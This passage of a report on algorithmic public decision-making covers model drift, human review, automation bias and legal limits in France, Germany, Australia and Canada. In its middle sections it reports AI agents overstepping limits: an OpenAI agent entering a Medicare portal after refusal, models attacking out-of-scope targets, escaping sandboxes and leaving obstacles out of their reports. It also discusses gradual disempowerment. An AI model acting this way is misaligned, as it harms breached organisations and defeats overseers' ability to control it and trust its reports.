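The benefits agency's fraud score could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that when the agency trained it, 100 claimants a year moved house three times, and 30 of them turned out to be ineligible. Then rents jump, landlords end leases, and 400 claimants a year move three times, but still only 30 of them are ineligible. The share has fallen from 30 per cent to 7.5 per cent, but the score still adds the same number of points for three moves, and an inspector who read the code would not find the problem.

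### When the model changes

Retraining on recent data is the usual fix for an outdated model, but it can introduce new errors. If the agency in the earlier example retrains its scoring model on its refusals from year three, nearly half of the "ineligible" examples will be people who were entitled to the money. The agency will also count most unflagged claims as honest, because nobody investigated them. The new model may then rate people who move often as even riskier, because caseworkers refused so many of them.

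Suppliers change models too. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated the model that most of its users relied on, found that it had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. An agency that pays for an online scoring service runs a similar risk, because the supplier can replace the model overnight without changing how the caseworkers' screens look.

*Le coup de data permanent*, a French article on the law of algorithms, describes self-learning systems, which need no one to update them. That may suit a search engine, but it is harder to accept in an agency that must tell people which rule it applied to them.

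### The French rule on self-revising algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data-protection law that gave public authorities more freedom to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution. They objected that with self-learning algorithms, the administration might not know the rules it was applying. The Council upheld the provision in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, but limited how authorities may use it.

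The Council reasoned that the law only let authorities assess people's situations by rules and criteria that the controller (in the data-protection sense) had defined in advance. The administration had therefore not given up its power to make rules. The Council then held that the controller must master the algorithm and the way it evolves, so that the controller can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation therefore may not be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

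Suppose the benefits agency's software starts the week with the four-night threshold for living with a partner, and by Friday has learned from recent cases to use three. The agency refuses a claim that day, and the claimant asks why. The staff cannot give her a true explanation, because nobody at the agency chose three nights and they may not know the number has changed.

Under the decision, an agency can still use a learning system if it freezes the model after training, approves each new version before use, and can explain the results. The Council does not specify what validation involves, so an official who approves a new version after looking at one accuracy figure has arguably validated it, even without learning that the threshold moved. The rule also covers only decisions based solely on the algorithm, so an agency can avoid it, as it can Germany's section 35a, by having a caseworker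 click to approve each decision.

The principle has lasted, and a Conseil constitutionnel file for a 2023 case lists the decision among its precedents on algorithms. In that case, the Conseil accepted experimental camera software for the Paris Olympics, partly because the law kept its development and any later changes under human control. Neither ruling would have helped with the sepsis program, because it had not revised any rules.

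### When the system pursues a stand-in

A computer can only pursue a target that someone has expressed as data. A widely used American program picked patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs well, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as less needy. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in 2019 that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

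In this case the gap existed from the start, and the system's controllers did not know about it. The gap can widen when people or systems get better at hitting the target. If the benefits agency judges its score by money saved, a version that flags people who are unlikely to appeal will look like an improvement.

AI agents add another difficulty because they can look for unanticipated ways to reach the target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in July 2026 that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. By that definition, pursuing a stand-in can lead directly to the fourth form of drift.

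### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government documents, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models.

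OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and said that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, but said that the agent got in after the portal had refused it certain information.

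OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done until August. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, but the company did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. The month's delay before the email cannot count as drift, because the company already knew about the incident.

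The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without its email. By then the company had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

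The inquiry's committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory safety requirements and a new regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the plans include "significant penalties". The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. One would stop regulators from basing penalties on what companies must report about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. This would encourage disclosure but make some incidents harder to punish.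 None of these measures is law yet, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

### What the tests found

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September (UK AISI, 2026). In a simulation, AISI gave models a security task with defined targets and counted how often they completed an attack on software outside those targets. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

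These figures do not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. AISI also tried stricter wording, which confined the task to local components that it named. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions do not fully explain the behaviour. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval. Such a reply would be a poor defence for a human contractor who broke into another firm's systems.

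OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when given a difficult or impossible task, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had built this test after its agents escaped an evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both results can be right, since a model may stop repeating a known failure and still produce a different one. AISI says that finding failures not seen in earlier models remains an open technical problem.

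In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the company was trying to balance persistence against restraint. A model must be persistent to be useful on hard tasks, but it is more likely to cross a limit if it never gives up.

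GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. OpenAI found that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This may matter as much to a controller as the scope problem, because an agency that relies only on its agent's own account may not find out that anything went wrong.

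### Usurpation

Chinese legal writing uses the term *jianyue* (僭越), or usurpation, for a tool that takes the place of the person who should decide. The word traditionally describes someone who assumes the privileges of a higher rank, such as a minister who behaves like the emperor. Li Jialun (2024), in *算法僭越的归位治理*, applies it to algorithms. The law ordinarily separates subjects, who decide and bear responsibility, from objects, which subjects use. Li argues that algorithms blur this line, weaken people's initiative and let the resulting risks escape liability.

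Usurpation can occur without drift, as when a fraud score works exactly as its designers intended but caseworkers stop forming their own views. The agent in the Medicare portal, by contrast, drifted without anyone deferring to it, because nobody at OpenAI was watching it closely enough to defer.

Li finds that usurpation causes different problems in different branches of law. In private law, it mostly affects consumers' and companies' decisions. In administrative law, it tends to concern the value choices built into public services, such as how many families an agency is willing to refuse wrongly in order to catch one more fraud. In criminal justice, it affects basic rights. Li's remedy is *guiwei* (归位), or returning things to their proper places. Under this remedy, the law should expose the subject hidden behind the algorithm and discipline the object that has overstepped.

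The usurper metaphor is imperfect because an algorithm, unlike most usurpers, is not a person who can be punished. Li's call to expose the hidden subject partly addresses this problem. In the benefits agency, that subject might be the manager who preselected "refuse".

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry from single decisions to whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

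Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants to refuse benefits unlawfully needs caseworkers to do it, and some of them will object, resign or talk to a journalist. But people can also have influence for other reasons. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but still have great influence at elections. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' rights also depend on officials and judges willing to enforce them.

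The second premise is that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles, and that competition will push organizations to use it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Accidents, costs or legislation could interrupt that progress. Interruptions so far have been short; OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an incident on 20 September 2026 and resumed on 1 October. The argument also depends on continued substitution rather than a single breakthrough. Legislatures could still reserve certain roles for people, as they already do for judges and jurors in many countries.

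The next step in the argument is that people's influence will shrink as institutions need them less, even if they keep their formal rights. Voters could still elect a parliament, but if AI systems drafted its laws, ran its agencies and supplied most of its information, the vote might change little. However, governments, including those of Poland and Britain, have withdrawn systems under outside pressure, though this would be much harder for an agency that has lost its experienced caseworkers.

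The last premise is that losses in one area spread to others. A company that earns large profits with few employees can spend those profits on lobbying, and a friendlier government may then let it automate more. But institutions also check each other, as when a court stops an agency or a newspaper exposes a company. The argument includes no measurements to show whether these checks would outweigh the spread.

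Kulveit and colleagues conclude from these premises that the loss could become an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future. One objection is that AI systems have owners, so if ordinary people lose influence, a few executives and officials may gain it. That would be oligarchy, not the disempowerment of humanity. The reply is that owners also compete with each other, and those who insist on understanding every decision their systems make may lose to those who don't. That is possible, but the step from weaker influence to permanent loss is the least supported part of the argument.

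*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a narrower, economic version in which AI displaces people from viable jobs until they cannot afford basic needs. A state could prevent that outcome with generous payments, but people would not regain influence if they depended for those payments on an agency whose software nobody could question.

### What the controllers chose

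The word "drift" is convenient for controllers because it suggests that nobody caused the outcome. In the Medicare case, Kwon told the inquiry that agents can do unintended things when people use them "in an accidental way, which is what happened here". The breach may have been an accident, but OpenAI chose the research task, deliberately gave the agent live internet access and ran it without the usual safeguards.

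UK AISI reports a similar incident in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents took 19 actions beyond the permitted scope across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The testers had authorised attacks only on simulated networks but had also switched on live internet access. OpenAI reports that they did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and could not use that access, which AISI regards as a possible contributing cause. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* concludes that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own, but that people can easily set them up to attack.

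This explains only part of the record, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes ignored explicit limits. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, so setting a limit does not guarantee that it will hold. But controllers can restrict what an agent can reach even when they cannot predict what it will do. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company also requires access limits to hold even when an agent tries to get round them, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

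The law distinguishes between intending an act and making it possible. The Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data generally requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI can plausibly deny both, and in October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law. But lack of intention is not a defence to negligence, and a company that has already reported a similar incident will find it harder to argue that a new one was unforeseeable.

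The benefits agency makes similar choices on a smaller scale. It cannot control rents, but it can decide whether to retest the score after they rise. It picks the past refusals the model learns from, and it signs the contract that lets a supplier change the model without notice. If it used an AI agent to check claimants' income, it would also decide whose bank records the agent could open.

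## Whether human review keeps the power in human hands

Most laws on algorithms rely on a person to check the output before it takes effect. That check can weaken without anyone noticing. In the hypothetical benefits agency, caseworkers signed every refusal, but the share of wrong flags they corrected fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

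- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the National Law Review, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment.

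Article 14's duty about automation bias is weak, because a training session can make caseworkers aware of the bias and nobody has to show that they catch more errors afterwards. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

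Under data-protection law, the quality of human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the British regulator, the ICO, expects reviewers to understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision and have the authority to change it. They must review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

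In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

Organizations often believe they meet the standard when they do not. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers it contacted regarded their recruitment software as a support for human decisions. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review all the scores, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, so one recruitment round can contain both human and automated decisions.

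The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) proposes "a presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. As a precaution, the organization would then treat the system as if it ran by itself. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

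### What override data can reveal

Besides automation bias, review can fail through selective adherence, where reviewers follow the system when its output fits a stereotype and question it otherwise, or through under-reliance, where they reject good advice. The overall rate at which caseworkers override the software can mislead an agency trying to detect these three problems.

Suppose the fraud score flags 1,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly. The invented figures below compare four caseworkers who each review all the flagged claims.

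| Caseworker | Wrong flags cleared (of 400) | Correct flags cleared (of 600) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 240 | 0 | 24% |
| Automation bias | 40 | 0 | 4% |
| Under-reliance | 300 | 300 | 60% |
| Guessing | 96 | 144 | 24% |

A careful caseworker and one who guesses can override an algorithm's flags at the same rate, so the agency has to find out independently which flags were wrong to tell them apart.

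The overall override rate can also hide selective adherence. If half the claimants have foreign-sounding names, a caseworker might clear 12 per cent of their claims and 36 per cent of everyone else's, for an overall rate of 24 per cent. The agency would detect this only if it compared the two groups and checked that the flags were equally reliable for both.

### Officials and judges

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithms more than human experts (automation bias) and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype (selective adherence). Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, which involved 605 and 904 citizens, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.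 In the second, they followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If that plausible explanation is right, the result might not last.

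Field evidence from Pennsylvania is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the call workers followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's account, which the score did not use.

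Studies of judges conflict. Kentucky's judges largely returned to their old habits after the state introduced risk scores. The economist Alex Albright found that they were also more likely to depart from the recommended lenient bail terms when a moderate-risk defendant was Black, a pattern consistent with selective adherence. In a 2025 paper on American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

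In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a risk score did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that the score alone would have done worse than the judge. The studies covered different courts and tools, and Angelova and colleagues concentrated on overrides, while the Wisconsin trial compared whole sets of decisions. They don't establish whether judges or algorithms are better in general. But the judges in both studies were free to depart from the score, which shows that this freedom cannot by itself guarantee good review.

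Training can change how much judges use a system. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts to three groups. Two groups could use JudgeGPT, an assistant built for the country's trial courts, and one of those groups was also trained on the tool itself. Judges with that training were more likely to adopt it. Wider use could improve judgments or increase automation bias.

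### Advice from language models

Unlike a score, a language model's output includes reasons in fluent prose. These might help reviewers spot mistakes, but an experiment with 46 physicians suggests that they can also make mistakes harder to spot. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent without help to 82.6 per cent with the model's help. The model cited sources, and participants judged whether each one supported its answer.

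Physicians were more willing to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected when it came with a supporting citation (77 per cent, up from 34). But they also resisted incorrect advice less often (35 per cent, down from 92). The citations therefore reduced under-reliance but worsened automation bias. Average accuracy still improved, but a patient is worse off if their doctor abandons a correct diagnosis.

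Warnings and general training may not prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, and those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse.

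Other trials found much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted the model's errors in 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2 per cent. The model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted 10 per cent of its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found pure automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

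In a study closer to the benefits agency's work, researchers recruited caseworkers from nonprofit outreach organizations in Los Angeles and asked them difficult but realistic questions about clients. Without a chatbot, the caseworkers answered 49 per cent correctly. Chatbots that were 96 to 100 per cent accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76 per cent. The caseworkers would have scored at least 20 points higher if they had copied the chatbots' answers. They couldn't have known that in advance, but the gap shows how much accuracy people can lose by relying too little on a chatbot.

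A person and a machine working together will not necessarily outperform either one alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which two ways of working with AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but they did not automatically beat the AI working alone.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers measure automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. The medical trials measured how much harm bad advice does. A caseworker who trusts the software and an experienced colleague equally, and trusts both too much, would show no bias on the first measure but serious bias on the second, which matters more to a claimant.

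How well human review works probably depends partly on what else the reviewer knows. The call workers in Allegheny County had a separate account of the family, whereas a physician who checks a model's persuasive answer against a citation the model supplied has less independent evidence. The way the advice is presented also matters. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Some saw AI advice by default, while others had to click for it or received prompts to reflect. AI could reduce familiar errors of judgment, but the effect depended on the presentation and the type of error.

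Few of these experiments resemble working with an algorithm for years. A caseworker who has seen 5,000 correct flags may treat the next one differently from a volunteer who has seen six. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials that account for this repeated exposure.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies still make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can promise that a human will catch the errors. In his view, this promise also shifts blame from agency leaders and software vendors to front-line staff when something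 goes wrong.

The first claim is too broad, given what the call workers in Allegheny County achieved. The second claim can hold even if the first is not true everywhere. An agency can win approval for a poor fraud score by pointing to its caseworkers, even if nobody has checked how many errors they catch. If they correct 10 per cent of the errors, they provide little of the protection the agency promised.

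The claim about blame needs qualifying because the agency usually remains the defendant in law, so a claimant need not accept that one caseworker was careless. But the agency may still discipline the caseworker who missed the error in her sixtieth file, without changing the software or the workload. She also has reason to fear overriding a flag that later proves correct, since the agency will know that she cleared the claim.

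One reply is that better review would solve the problem. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload per shift, staff who can halt the whole system without reprisal, and two independent reviewers for decisions with legal effects. It also suggests that organizations periodically test how staff decide without the system, to prevent blind trust in it. After a failure, the organization should look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. These measures address the caseworker's working conditions, which Article 14 barely mentions.

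They cost money, though, and a second reviewer who sees the same preselected "refuse" may repeat the first one's mistake. In its own checklist, the EDPS agrees with Green that a system that often needs human correction to avoid harm should not go into use until its developers have fixed it.

Green's own remedy goes further by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve the agency's case before the system went live. The benefits agency could get some of that evidence from a small test. It could take 100 old claims that investigators know the score flagged wrongly, mix them with correctly flagged claims, and give them all to caseworkers under a normal workload. If the caseworkers cleared 85 of the 100 wrongly flagged claims, the agency could reasonably rely on them. If they cleared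 15, it would need a better score or a different kind of review.

Such a test would not determine how many errors are tolerable. It might also overstate how well caseworkers usually perform, since they would probably read more carefully if they knew about it. Even so, it would give the agency a measured failure rate in place of an assumption, which would make it much harder to blame that rate on one caseworker.

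### The duty to inquire

Human review can also be judged by what English public law requires officials to find out before they decide. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a newly elected council near Manchester wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and abandon a plan for comprehensive schools. The Education Secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the comprehensive plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

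*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies this duty to what the legal scholar Oliver Butler calls "augmented" decisions, in which AI assists an official without replacing them. British safeguards for solely automated decisions do not cover augmented decisions if the official is meaningfully involved. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on a system must inquire into its suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the individual case. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the statute and on how far the official relies on the output.

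If a caseworker telephones the woman who moved three times to escape a violent partner and checks her documents, the caseworker relies little on the fraud score, so the agency may need to know only roughly how it works. If the caseworker refuses her claim mainly because of the score, the agency should have asked whether anyone had tested it on people who move often, and whether a tool built to select claims for checking is suitable for refusing them. One caseworker cannot run such tests, but the duty falls on the public authority, which can run them centrally and tell its staff the results.

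In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that the authority itself mainly decides what to investigate. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information (the *Wednesbury* standard). Even if further inquiry would have been sensible, the missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational. But in *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

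Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq discusses, doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough. He argues that the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq answers that the existing standard already allows for this, because what a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies substantially on a system's recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central, and a court can then expect more inquiry without changing the threshold for intervention.

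The two approaches would often lead to the same result. If the benefits agency asked its supplier nothing, it would probably lose under either. They differ when the agency made inadequate inquiries. Suppose it received a two-page report stating that the score was 90 per cent accurate, and never asked about particular groups of claimants. Under *Wednesbury*, a judge might accept that a reasonable agency could have been satisfied with the report. On Craig's approach, the judge could ask whether the report was good enough, given that the claimant might lose her home.

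Huq's argument is easier for a judge to adopt now because it extends settled law, but Craig's would protect more claimants. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave a lecture on the ways judicial review is and is not yet suited to scrutinising AI.

Either version would give the agency a reason to test its reviewers, because it needs to know their error rate to judge whether it can rely on the score. *AI in local decision-making*, written for local authorities by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to satisfy *Tameside* if it cannot explain where its key data came from or how good they are. A claimant in a judicial review can also expect some help with the evidence, because English public authorities have a duty to explain candidly to the court how they reached the decision, and an agency that asked its supplier nothing would have to disclose that.

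## Limits set before use: authorising law, assessment, registers and change control

Legislators and ministries can also make an agency answer such questions before its system affects anyone. They can set the system's mandate in advance in four main ways: a statute that authorises the system, an impact assessment, an entry in a public register, and rules on which later changes need new approval.

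### The German judgment on police data

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data-analysis platform from the American company Palantir. The police used it, under the name hessenDATA, to link previously separate databases, along with phone records and data from seized mobile phones. The state parliament gave the platform its own legal basis only in 2018, after the practice was established. By the end of 2022, the police were using the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it. In about 12,000 of these cases, the police relied on a power to prevent crimes as a precaution, which required no identifiable danger.

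Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, struck down that power on 16 February 2023. Its judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), treats the analysis of stored data as a new interference with people's rights, separate from the original collection, because combining data can produce new knowledge about a person. A burglary victim, for example, gives the police her phone number so that they can reach her. She does not expect software to link her to a suspect who once called her.

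How serious the interference is depends mainly on which data the police may use and what the software may do with them. A legislature can therefore allow powerful analysis, but only when specific facts point to a danger to something as important as life or liberty. Alternatively, it can allow analysis earlier, but then the statute itself must narrow the data and the methods enough to make the interference much milder. Such a statute must set the basic rules on which datasets the platform may include, limit the degree of automation and explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

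The police cannot replace these limits with cautious settings of their own, since they could change the settings later. They may work out technical details but must document and publish them. The judges justified this on the practical ground that people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, so the courts get few cases in which to refine the law.

A statute of this kind addresses the reuse of data and the transfer of power between departments. If the benefits agency's statute listed the data its fraud score may use, and the population registry was not on the list, the agency would need an amendment before it could count changes of address against anyone. The judgment concerns policing, and a benefits score would probably face milder requirements. But the score shares two of the features the judges considered aggravating. A machine evaluates individuals, and people who have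 done nothing wrong may be investigated as a result.

### Australia's unfinished framework

Australian drafting practice focuses on who makes the decision. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want new legislation, a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision itself. This supports the view that agencies without a clause like section 6A of the social security legislation lack the power to let a computer decide. The Office explains that Senate committees then check whether a proposed clause covers discretionary decisions, and whether the system might apply fixed criteria where the official should judge each case on its merits.

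Parliament still writes these clauses one statute at a time. The Robodebt Royal Commission called for a consistent framework. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, summarises a public consultation on such a framework, which ended in January 2025. The government has since put the Attorney-General in charge of developing rules for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

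On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still preparing its own safeguards. More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still had no general statute on automated decisions.

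An agency can argue, as agencies can under Germany's section 35a, that it does not need express authority as long as a caseworker clicks to approve each refusal.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to new systems in most federal departments since April 2020. It covers systems that help an official make an administrative decision as well as those that make the decision themselves. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a score that an officer sees during the process, so the fraud score would be covered even though a caseworker signs every refusal.

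Before the department starts using such a system, it must complete and publish an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures that reduce risk, worth up to 75. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into. The table lists the main requirements in the directive's 2023 version.

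| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | May be automated | May be automated | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
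| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The latest revision, dated 24 June 2025, strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Under the scoring rules, a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. Suppose the fraud score receives 90 of the 169 risk points. That is 53 per cent, which puts it in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also earns 60 of the 75 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent. The system drops to Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. Consulting the public and protecting data may be good measures, but they do not replace a caseworker who hears why someone moved house.

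Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but on risk questions, a department that never asked its supplier how the model works could receive a lower risk score than one that asked and got a worrying answer. The directive partly offsets this by requiring departments to keep every released version of a supplier's software and to secure the right to test it, though that right is useful only if the department has staff who can do the testing.

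The evidence on compliance is thin. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments about five years after the directive appeared. That looks low, but the expected number was unknown because the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI systems, as Treasury Board official Kara Beckles told Global News. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* lists increasing and verifying compliance among the goals of the latest review, which suggests that the government was not satisfied either.

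The directive is also government policy, not a statute, and it does not cover some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the national child benefit.

### What registers leave out

Public registers could supply the missing list of systems. They address growth that nobody outside the agency can see. A claimant, a journalist or another department cannot object to a system without knowing that it exists.

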